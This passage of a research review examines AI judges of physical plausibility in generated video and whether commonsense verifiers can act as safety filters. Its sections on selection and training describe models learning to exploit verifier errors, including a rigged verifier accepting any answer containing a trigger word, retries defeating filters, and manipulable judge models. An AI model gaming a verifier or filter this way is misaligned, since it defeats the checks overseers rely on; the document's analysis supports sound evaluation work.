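Motamed and colleagues then trained an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, on 3,482 clips, about half of them impossible. One version had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other, TRAVL, also had new layers that track small image patches from frame to frame. The table gives accuracy on a real-or-implausible question and on answers with explanations, which people graded.

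| LLaVA-NeXT version | Real clips, verdict only (%) | Impossible clips, verdict only (%) | Real clips, explained (%) | Impossible clips, explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained on this task | 98.7 | 10.0 | 98.7 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.3 | 83.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 |
| TRAVL | 57.3 | 84.0 | 47.3 | 52.7 |

With TRAVL, the model rejected 84% of the impossible clips, up from 10%, but it also wrongly rejected 42.7% of the real clips, up from 1.3%. This was more than a change of threshold, because selectivity (here, the rejection rate for impossible clips minus that for real ones) rose from 0.09 to 0.29 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.41 with TRAVL. The larger gain with TRAVL shows that following the patches helped. But a model that rejects more than two in five real clips would be a poor filter for ordinary footage.

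The last column suggests that some correct rejections were made for the wrong reasons. The fine-tuned model rejected 83.3% of the impossible clips but gave a correct account of only 34.0%. TRAVL narrowed this gap but did not close it.

Every possible clip in the test is camera footage and every impossible one is generated, so even with the shared first frame, a judge could score well by recognising generated video instead of judging the physics. TRAVL wrongly rejected many real clips, so it had not learned to do this reliably, but it may still have used some cues that a video was generated.

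### Why judges assume that footage is real

Wang and colleagues designed their own test to block this shortcut. Its 250 possible clips include generated ones without physical errors, and its 250 impossible clips are ones that video generators produced unintentionally from ordinary prompts.

| Judge | Possible clips accepted (%) | Impossible clips rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 (8 billion parameters) | 97.6 | 10.4 |
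| Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion) | 96.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 86.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL (30 billion) | 90.0 | 58.4 |
| PhyDetEx (7 billion) | 89.2 | 75.6 |

PhyDetEx is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL trained on 2,588 pairs of clips. For each pair, a language model rewrote the caption of a real clip to describe something impossible, and a video generator made a clip from the new caption. Training raised the share of impossible clips the model detected by 18 percentage points and slightly raised the share of possible clips it accepted.

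TRAVL's false rejects are therefore not an inevitable result of training. It is unclear why PhyDetEx avoided them. Its closely matched training pairs may have helped, but it also started from a model that already detected more than half of the impossible clips, while LLaVA-NeXT detected a tenth. The two groups also used different tests.

Wang and colleagues attribute the bias towards "plausible" to training data. Vision models learn mostly from real footage, in which impossible events are rare, so they come to treat any clip as real and therefore possible. This default is sensible for ordinary footage. If only one clip in 1,000 is impossible, a motion that is 50 times as likely in an impossible clip as in a possible one still leaves odds of about 20 to 1 that the clip is possible.

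To test the explanation, the researchers told judges that the clips in an older collection, Impossible Videos, were generated. With this hint, the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 rejected 90.5% of the impossible clips, up from 65.2%. But it accepted only 51.5% of the possible ones, down from 78.0%, though these were all real footage. The gap between its rejection rates for impossible and possible clips hardly changed (0.43 before, 0.42 after), so the hint acted like a stricter threshold. The gap widened somewhat for a smaller InternVL2.5, and the hint hardly affected the largest Qwen2.5-VL.

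This supports the idea that assumptions about a clip's source affect the verdict. It is weaker evidence about where those assumptions come from, because nobody trained a vision model from scratch on data with more impossible events to see whether the bias disappeared.

Training can also do little more than shift a model's bias. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 on 660 pairs of expected and unexpected events. Its accuracy on their own test rose from 56.0% to 71.4%. On IntPhys2, an outside test with computer-generated scenes, its accuracy rose from 6.9% to 56.7% on impossible events but fell from 93.5% to 45.5% on possible ones. Its overall accuracy on IntPhys2 went from 50.2% to 51.1%, still about the level of chance.

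### Sharp pictures and correct physics

A judge may also mistake a good-looking film for a physically correct one. *PhysVidBench* (Sanli, Tezcan and colleagues, 2025) compares three clips of a person hitting a nail with a stone. In one, the stone drives the nail into the wood. In another, the stone passes through the nail, and in the third it melts. VideoPhy-2 AutoEval, a vision model trained to rate physical correctness, gave all three the same score.

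Sanli and colleagues point to a likely cause. Better generators tend to make films that are sharper and contain fewer physical errors, so a judge trained on human ratings can do well by rewarding sharpness. The nail example shows that the judge missed the violations, but it doesn't show that sharpness was the reason. A test would be to blur correct clips, or find impossible clips as sharp as the correct ones, and see how the scores change. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) reports a result that fits the sharpness explanation. On 1,146 films, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.54 for clarity and 0.37 for plausibility.

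Sanli and colleagues propose an alternative that separates description from judgment. One model writes eight captions for a film, each with a different emphasis, such as materials or the order of events. A language model without access to the film then uses the captions to answer questions like whether a nail moves into the wood. Fifteen people answered the same questions after watching 120 films. The caption method's answers correlated with theirs at 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the generator, compared with 0.21 to 0.47 for the best vision model that judged the films directly. Two other vision models answered "yes" to nearly every question.

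"Yes" always counted as the physically correct answer, so those two models would have passed almost any film. The design also limits which errors the caption method can find, because it checks whether the expected effects occur. A film in which the nail goes in while the hammerer's other hand disappears could pass unless a question covers the hand.

### Asking for particular errors

In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) tested ten open vision models on 439 generated clips of robots doing tasks such as pouring and wiping. People had rated each clip's physical plausibility from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as plausible. When the researchers asked the models directly how plausible each clip was, the average AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

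They then asked the models specifically whether objects passed through each other, appeared or vanished, floated, changed shape impossibly, or moved with nothing touching them, and told them to ignore whether the robot succeeded and how much motion there was. On the 320 clips whose prompts described only what the first frame showed, the average AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.64. Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters improved from 0.55 to 0.75 on these clips, and from 0.645 to 0.720 on a separate collection of films not limited to robots. Two of the ten models did not benefit.

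The models therefore had more relevant information than their answers to the direct question showed. But the new question added both a list of errors and an instruction to disregard success and motion, so the gain may come from either or both.

The full PhysicsLENS evaluator combines the answers of all ten models with measurements of motion, such as how many tracked points vanish in the middle of the picture. It reached an AUC of 0.72 over all clips and 0.71 on the 119 clips whose prompts stated a property that the first frame didn't show. Scoring each of those 119 clips by the average rating of the generator that made it, without looking at the clip, gave an AUC of 0.72.

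That works because the generators differ so much. Raters found 21 of MAGI's 30 clips plausible, 13 of HunyuanVideo's 29, 8 of Cosmos's 30 and 5 of Wan's 30. The pairs of plausible and implausible clips behind an AUC are of two kinds. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both clips come from the same generator, then

$$\text{AUC} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ and $A_{\text{between}}$ are the AUCs on pairs from the same generator and from different ones. The 47 plausible and 72 implausible clips form 3,384 pairs, and only 698 of them (21%) come from one generator. Knowing the generator puts 79% of the remaining pairs in the right order. On the 698 it can only tie, which counts as 0.5. The total is 0.73, close to the reported figure.

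An evaluator that had only learned to recognise each generator's style could get the same result. Style doesn't help when all the clips come from one generator, so the evaluator has to respond to what happens in each clip. Developers would also compare clips from a single generator when training it or choosing the best of several attempts. On these comparisons, the full evaluator's AUC was 0.67 for the 119 clips, against 0.5 for generator identity. It detects something about individual clips, but ranks about a third of the pairs wrongly.

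Some of that shortfall may come from the ratings. Each clip received one rating, from a member of the research team, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

The ratings also show that a clip can be physically plausible without doing what the prompt asked. MAGI's robots often hardly moved, which left few opportunities for error, and they completed only 6.7% of the tasks on those 119 clips. When a prompt said that the tea in a pot was as thick as molasses, all four generators showed it pouring like ordinary tea. A judge that sees only the clip can't detect this error, because nothing about the pouring looks wrong. Of the 47 plausible clips, 34 mostly or completely failed to show the property stated in the prompt.

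### Seeing and knowing

A judge can wrongly accept an impossible clip because it fails to detect what happened, or because it detects the event but does not classify it as a violation. Zhao and colleagues came closest to separating these errors. They compared the untrained InternVL2.5's descriptions with its verdicts for the unexpected clip in each of 168 test pairs. Of these clips, 127 show something impossible and 41 show something possible but surprising, such as a ball that rolls past a row of dominoes and leaves them standing.

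The model described the decisive facts correctly in only 9 of the 127 impossible clips, and it still reached the wrong verdict on 6 of those 9 because it explained the impossible event as normal. It described 15 of the 41 surprising clips correctly and reached the wrong verdict on only one of those 15. Most errors therefore began with a wrong description. The model also sometimes failed to recognise a violation it had described correctly, but 9 clips are too few to estimate how often this happens.

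A model may describe an event wrongly even when it can detect the relevant visual details. In one example, a related model described the ball as hitting the dominoes, but when given a single frame and asked about positions, it correctly reported a gap between them. Expectation may have shaped the description after the visual information had reached the model. Extra training on physics questions made that model's account of the nonexistent collision more elaborate, so more knowledge does not necessarily help.

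Other work suggests that the visual signal needed to detect a violation is often available. *GEOPHYS* (2026) uses existing vision models without further training or prompting. It tracks how their internal representation changes from frame to frame, which tends to be smooth for natural motion and disrupted by a violation. This method detected 93.3% of violations on IntPhys2, where the judge that Zhao and colleagues trained performed at chance. The paper does not argue that these models understand physics. An abrupt change in the representation can reveal that something odd happened without any knowledge of why it is impossible.

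The other studies can't separate errors in describing a video from errors in judging it, so a wrong explanation in the TRAVL test could come from either. The gains from hints and targeted questions suggest that models have knowledge they don't use, but a question about vanishing objects may also help a model detect them. Sanli and colleagues separate description from judgment, which makes errors easier to trace. In a manual check, their captions included 98.5% of the relevant events, but that figure doesn't count events that never happened and were added to a caption because they were expected.

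More recent models do better, and not all of them lean towards "plausible". In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to rate real and generated films from 1 to 5. Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 gave most films a 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 defaulted to 1, rejecting much real footage. The rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.61 for GPT-6 Sol, against 0.33 for the older GPT-5.2, and 0.57 for Claude Opus 5.5, against 0.45 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. All real films had a reference score of 5, so part of the correlation may come from recognising real footage.

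When a question made clear that a film contained a violation, GPT-6 Sol chose the right diagnosis and correction from a list 88% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 87% of the time. They were less precise about when the violation happened. On average, the time span marked by GPT-6 Sol overlapped with the span people had marked for 53% of their combined length, compared with 55% for Claude Opus 5.5.

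## Can a commonsense verifier serve as a safety filter?

A safety filter stands between a model and its users, or between a robot's planner and its motors, and blocks whatever looks dangerous. A commonsense verifier is a tempting choice for this job because it is fast and needs no reference text. The case for using one has five premises:

1. The danger shows in the statement that the verifier judges.
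2. The verifier's accuracy on a test carries over to use.
3. Its calibration survives a change of input.
4. Its errors stay rare when someone selects or trains outputs to pass it.
5. Several verifiers cover each other's errors.

A filter that is the only safeguard needs the first four, and people often cite the fifth in response to doubts about them. A filter that only decides what a person should review first needs much less, and the evidence supports this use far better.

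### Premise 1: the danger shows in the statement

Spraying WD-40 on squeaking brake discs may well stop the squeak, but because WD-40 is a lubricant, it may also stop the brakes from working. A verifier that scores truth could correctly accept the claim that the spray stops the squeak. To work as a safety filter, it has to score a different claim, such as "following this advice could injure someone".

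The brake advice comes from *SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022), which pairs 367 everyday scenarios with 1,095 safe and 370 unsafe pieces of advice. The unsafe advice began as posts on two joke forums. Posts were included if at least four in five crowd workers thought they could cause physical harm and at least three in five thought a child might not know better. When asked whether each text could cause harm, GPT-3 judged 24% of the unsafe advice to be safe, including the brake advice, and 11% of the safe advice to be harmful.

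GPT-3 is obsolete, and later models answer questions about injuries much better. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built 319 scenarios from reports by US emergency departments for *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options 92% of the time on average. They were less accurate at predicting the effect of a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother about the pill. The best model chose correctly among "eliminates risk", "reduces risk", "increases risk" and "no effect" 74% of the time.

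A filter for robot plans has to answer the second kind of question. But not all of the 26% of answers that were wrong are dangerous, since mistaking "reduces" for "eliminates" is less serious than missing an increase. These models are more than a year old. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower in short generated videos than in text, and GPT-5's was 40% lower.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could list the hazards in 404 laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 68%, but partly because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. A model can therefore raise its score by listing more hazards, a weakness this test shares with any one-sided test.

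*PhysDox* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error. Experts wrote 683 plans for recording heartbeats, muscle activity and other body signals. Of these, 232 are valid, 74 have a minor issue and 377 have a fatal flaw. In one flawed plan, a 5 mm metal plate stands between a radar and the person whose heartbeat it should detect. The equipment is real and the signal processing is standard, but the radar waves never reach the chest. The table gives results for four models, using the majority of each model's three judgments on every plan.

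| Model | Fatal flaws not called fatal (%) | Valid plans flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.2 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.4 | 25.9 |

The two columns use different thresholds. A "minor" verdict counts as a miss if the plan has a fatal flaw and as a false alarm if the plan is valid. A filter that held back every plan with any flag would miss fewer flaws. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it would pass 5.3% of the fatally flawed plans and hold back 31.9% of the valid ones. Two domain experts who took the same test called 96.5% of the fatal flaws fatal.

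Most of these flaws make an experiment useless rather than harmful. The 33 clinically unsafe plans are closer to what a safety filter has to catch, and they are the part of the test that most resembles common sense. One of them involves putting a catheter into the arteries of healthy volunteers to check a blood-pressure sensor. People without relevant training caught 91% of these plans, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 55% for Claude Opus 4.7, which also had a report from an automatic rule checker. The untrained people caught only 18% of the sampling-rate errors, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

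*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) argues that an evaluation has to examine the actions a robot's model chooses, because the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the scene, even when nothing in the instruction is dangerous. In an invented example, "put the pan on the cloth" is harmless if the pan is cold but dangerous if it is hot. The paper writes each danger as a logical condition on the state of the scene, so that a program can check a plan and always return the same verdict. This removes the errors of a learned judge but covers only the dangers that someone has written down.

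A verifier works well when it receives the scene, the whole plan and enough help in knowing what to look for. *SayDo* (2026), a test of robot safety, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge models' answers against a rubric for each task. The author labelled 50 of the answers without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the judge on 48. Both disagreements were false alarms. The judge had passed 33 answers to hazardous tasks and their safe alternatives, and the author considered none of them unsafe, although a sample this small cannot rule out an unsafe rate of up to about 9% among passed answers. The judge's help came from rubrics based on the task specifications, which a filter in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have.

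A commonsense verifier can also only work as a safety filter if it is asked whether a plan is safe. *Inspect Robots* (2026) put six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in control of a two-armed robot and gave them four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. For most of these instructions, no model refused more than 5% of the time, even though some of the tasks could start a fire. These results measure only refusals, and the same models might well have called the tasks dangerous if asked. That would be an argument for a separate filter, since a planner's failure to refuse is weak evidence that its plan is safe.

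In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to tests with only safe/unsafe verdicts, because a correct verdict doesn't establish that the model understood the hazard. A filter that blocks a dangerous plan for the wrong reason may pass another plan with the same hazard but without the detail that misled it.

### Premise 2: test accuracy carries over to use

Vera accepted 7 of ChatGPT's 27 mistakes and rejected 2 of the 27 corrections. Suppose it made errors at the same rates on 10,000 statements, of which 1% were false:

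| | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 74 | 733 |
| Accepted | 26 | 9,167 |

On the test, 91% of Vera's rejections were right. Here only 9% are, because there are 99 true statements for every false one. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $a$ for the share of false statements accepted and $r$ for the share of true statements rejected, the share of rejections that are right is

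$$\frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)\,r}$$

If 1% of statements are false, Vera could reject no more than 0.75% of true statements for half of its rejections to be right. That is about a tenth of the rate in the test. Showing with 95% confidence that a verifier's rate is this low would take a much larger test, with at least 400 true statements even if the verifier rejected none of them.

The counts in the table are very uncertain because each rate is calculated from 27 items. The 95% confidence intervals are 13 to 45 for accepted falsehoods and about 200 to 2,300 for rejected truths.

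The filter would still be useful because it lowers the share of falsehoods among the statements it accepts from 1% to about 0.3%. Someone who read all 807 rejected statements would find 74 falsehoods, or one in every 11, compared with one in 100 among statements chosen at random. The 733 false rejects may therefore be acceptable if a person reviews them, but not if the system silently deletes them.

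This arithmetic assumes that only the base rate changes, but there is evidence that the error rates change too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by the automatic checkers that developers use in training. It cites *Variation in Verification* (2026), in which a verifier without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are presumably harder to spot. A false-accept rate measured on an old ChatGPT's mistakes may therefore be far too low for the mistakes of its successors.

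A test can also be easier than a safety filter's job if it tells the verifier that a flaw exists. When Liu, Gu and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 that a plan had a fatal flaw, it picked the right kind of flaw from 12 options 73% of the time. When it first had to notice that something was wrong, the figure fell to 49%, because it never diagnosed the plans it failed to flag.

### Premise 3: calibration survives a change of input

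Conformal factuality is a method for turning a verifier's scores into a guarantee. It splits a model's answer into separate claims, scores each claim and deletes those that don't exceed a threshold. To set the threshold, one needs $n$ example questions with answers whose claims already have true/false labels. For each example, one finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. One then sorts these $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

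$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate one is willing to tolerate. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the claims left in a new answer are true.

With 50 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is 46. The answer to a new question also has a lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. If the question comes from the same source as the 50 examples, that threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 46/51 chance, just over 90%, of falling among the first 46, in which case the chosen threshold also removes all the false claims from the new answer.

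The guarantee holds even if the verifier is bad. The method can meet it by deleting nearly everything, since an answer with no claims left counts as free of errors. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so a filter could meet a 90% target overall with 99% on cooking and 50% on medicines, if questions about medicines were rare enough.

The argument requires new questions and answers to resemble the examples. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when they don't, using biographies, competition mathematics and questions typed into a search engine. They set the threshold with claims that GPT-4 wrote, then filtered answers from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large in mathematics. A few scoring methods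 stayed on target, but they deleted many true claims and were less dependable when other models wrote the answers.

The second test is more relevant to safety. The researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with falsehoods that a language model had written to sound plausible. The results fell further below the target as they replaced more claims. This can happen to a filter whenever a new model or topic brings more convincing errors than the examples contained.

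Planting convincing falsehoods in the examples as well restored the guarantee, but only when the examples contained enough of them. With 25% planted falsehoods in the answers but only 10% in the examples, the results were still far below the target. With 25% in both, the guarantee held, but many more answers were left empty. The scoring methods could not separate the planted falsehoods from the truths, so the threshold had to rise until it removed both.

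These scoring methods had reference texts, which a verifier like Vera lacks. But the guarantee broke because the inputs had changed, and that can happen to any verifier. If only the base rate changes, arithmetic can correct for it, as with Vera's score of 0.8. If the falsehoods themselves become more plausible, only new labelled examples will reveal the change.

### Premise 4: errors stay rare under selection

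Up to this point, the statements have reached the filter without regard to its verdicts. In practice, a system whose draft fails may simply write another. If a false draft passes with probability $a$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ false drafts passes is

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

Vera accepts 26% of falsehoods, so if its errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of accepting at least one of ten false statements. A verifier that accepted only 5% of falsehoods would still have a 40% chance.

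Independence is a pessimistic assumption. If Vera's mistake about eclipses depends only on the topic, ten rewordings of the false claim would all pass or all fail, and the chance would stay at 26%. Vera is sensitive to wording, so the real figure is probably between 26% and the figure calculated under independence.

Retrying does no harm on easy requests. If the system keeps drawing drafts until one passes, the share of false statements among those that pass is

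$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

where $\pi$ is now the share of false drafts for that particular request. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. With Vera's rates, a request for which 1% of drafts are false ends in a falsehood about 0.3% of the time. If 90% of the drafts are false, it does so 72% of the time, and if all of them are, always. Unlimited retries therefore defeat the filter on exactly the requests that most need one. If the system gave up after a single rejection, the filter would still block 74% of the requests that have no good answer.

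Training a model to pass the filter is a stronger kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a verifier rewards the ones it accepts, and training makes answers like those more common. Suppose that the verifier's errors are random. A wrong answer then earns a reward with probability $a$ and a right one with probability $1-r$. The difference,

$$J = 1 - a - r,$$

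is the same quantity as the selectivity of a verifier, and for Vera it is 0.67. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical analysis in which learning slows in proportion to $J$ but still goes in the right direction as long as $J$ is positive.

Experiments partly agree with the theory. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test. With correct rewards it reached 76%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory does not predict.

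Errors with a pattern are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues (2026) rigged a verifier to accept any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained a certain word. Training with this verifier reduced the share of correct answers to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

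Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Models don't exploit every pattern of error. In one experiment, weak tests of computer programs inflated the rewards but left the model's real skill unchanged. In another, a weak judge of medical answers wrongly credited more and more points as training went on, and these errors rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited points. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

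Many of a commonsense verifier's errors follow patterns that a model could learn to exploit. If the verifier favours sentences with negations, or rejects unusual combinations of words, a model trained to score well on it could learn to write bland denials. It is unknown how quickly this would happen. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. People can also deliberately manipulate judge models, and larger judges are not reliably harder to manipulate.

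One response is to keep the filter out of training and use a different check there. Another, which Egashira and colleagues tried, is to add a trusted check from time to time. A trusted check every tenth training step was enough to turn a lasting stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required one every second step, and even then the model kept using the word.

### Premise 5: several verifiers cover each other's errors

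*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven model families and found that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases; if they were independent, that figure would be about 0.02%.

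Some of these items are hard for people too, but the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of the people had agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the panel slightly worse (1.9 votes), apparently because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. With an average error correlation of 0.39, even an infinite panel would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

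*Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that a panel of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, provides only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent votes. It also tests models on pairs of responses about safety, which is closer to what a filter does. On these pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, although the models come from three different companies.

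Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent, but the weak models also make more errors. On general preference questions, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. However, the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

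None of these panel figures comes from a test of mathematics alone, whereas most of the evidence on training does. The figures also don't prove that panels are useless, because an effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel has and does not by itself predict how accurate its majority will be. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt had an effective number of about 2.6 votes, but it still did better than any single member.

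A safety filter need not take a majority vote. It could block a statement if either of two verifiers objects. Suppose that both have Vera's error rates, and that their errors have the correlation measured for the nine judges, 0.39, on true and false statements alike. The share of falsehoods that pass both is then

$$a^2 + 0.39\,a(1-a) \approx 0.14$$

Adding the second verifier cuts the false accept rate from 26% to 14%. It would have fallen to 7% if the two verifiers' errors had been independent. The false reject rate rises from 7% to 12%. Among the 10,000 statements, the pair would catch 86 falsehoods instead of 74 and wrongly reject about 1,150 true statements instead of 733.

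*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends choosing the voting rule using a small set of examples with trusted labels, which can reveal the mistakes the judges share. In the paper's trial on eight collections of factual claims, this procedure selected a simple majority vote every time, so the examples served as a safeguard but did not improve the result.

### What each remedy costs

Since no premise holds without qualification, a filter needs other safeguards around it. The main candidates reduce different errors.

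| Remedy | Error it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scope check | Both kinds, on statements that common sense can't settle | Those statements need another check |
| Abstention | Both kinds, on uncertain statements | Many statements get no verdict |
| Retrieved evidence | Mostly false rejects of new or unusual truths | Searches, and exposure to bad sources |
| Separate thresholds | Whichever error costs more for that type of statement | More of the other error, and labelled data for each type |
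| Human review | False rejects, and false accepts if reviewers also sample what passed | Time and expertise |

Vera's developers suggested guarding the verifier with a scope check, which would keep out claims it can't assess, such as one about yesterday's news. The check will sometimes misjudge whether a claim is in scope, and it does nothing about a dangerous statement that is plainly in scope, like the tip about the brakes.

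Abstention can be worthwhile even with a crude signal. In the PhysDox test, the best-scoring model's three answers agreed on 335 of the 683 plans. The model was right about 80% of those and 46% of the rest. A filter that abstained on every disagreement would be much more reliable, but it would leave about half the plans undecided. It also helps to know why a model is uncertain. *CATWAY* (2026) gives a robot's language model the scene, the instruction and its source, and has it classify the instruction as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot should ask the user a question, which a single low score wouldn't make obvious. The classification takes more computing because it samples ten answers per instruction.

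Checking claims against retrieved evidence can take little computing. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim did as well as large language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computing. But evidence doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found that a standard retrieval system often made models worse at laboratory safety. Liu, Gu and colleagues gave models a report from an automatic rule checker, which made DeepSeek V4 Flash more lenient. It flagged 9% of the valid plans instead of 25%, but missed 35% of the fatal flaws instead of 25%. With the report, GPT-5.5 flagged more valid plans and missed more fatal flaws.

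Separate thresholds follow from the same costs as the rule for deferring claims, $L$ for accepting a falsehood and $R$ for rejecting a truth. A filter that can't abstain should accept a statement only if its probability of being true exceeds

$$\frac{L}{L+R}$$

If accepting a falsehood is as harmful as rejecting a truth, as it might be for advice about pillows, the threshold would be 0.5. For advice about mixing household chemicals, accepting a falsehood might be 99 times as harmful, which would raise the threshold to 0.99. A threshold that high is useful only if the scores are accurate near the top of the scale, which is hard to check. If 1% of the statements scored 0.99 are false, a sample of 300 will contain only about three falsehoods, and each type of statement needs its own sample.

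Human review works best on what the filter has rejected. In the example with 10,000 statements, reviewers who read the 807 rejected ones could restore all 733 truths. To find the 26 falsehoods that passed, they would have to read the accepted statements, of which only about one in 350 is false. The choice of reviewer also matters. Domain experts caught 96.5% of all the fatal flaws in PhysDox, GPT-5.5 caught 84%, and untrained participants caught 51%. An untrained reviewer may be the better judge of whether a plan would hurt a volunteer, but a poor judge of whether a sensor takes enough samples per second.
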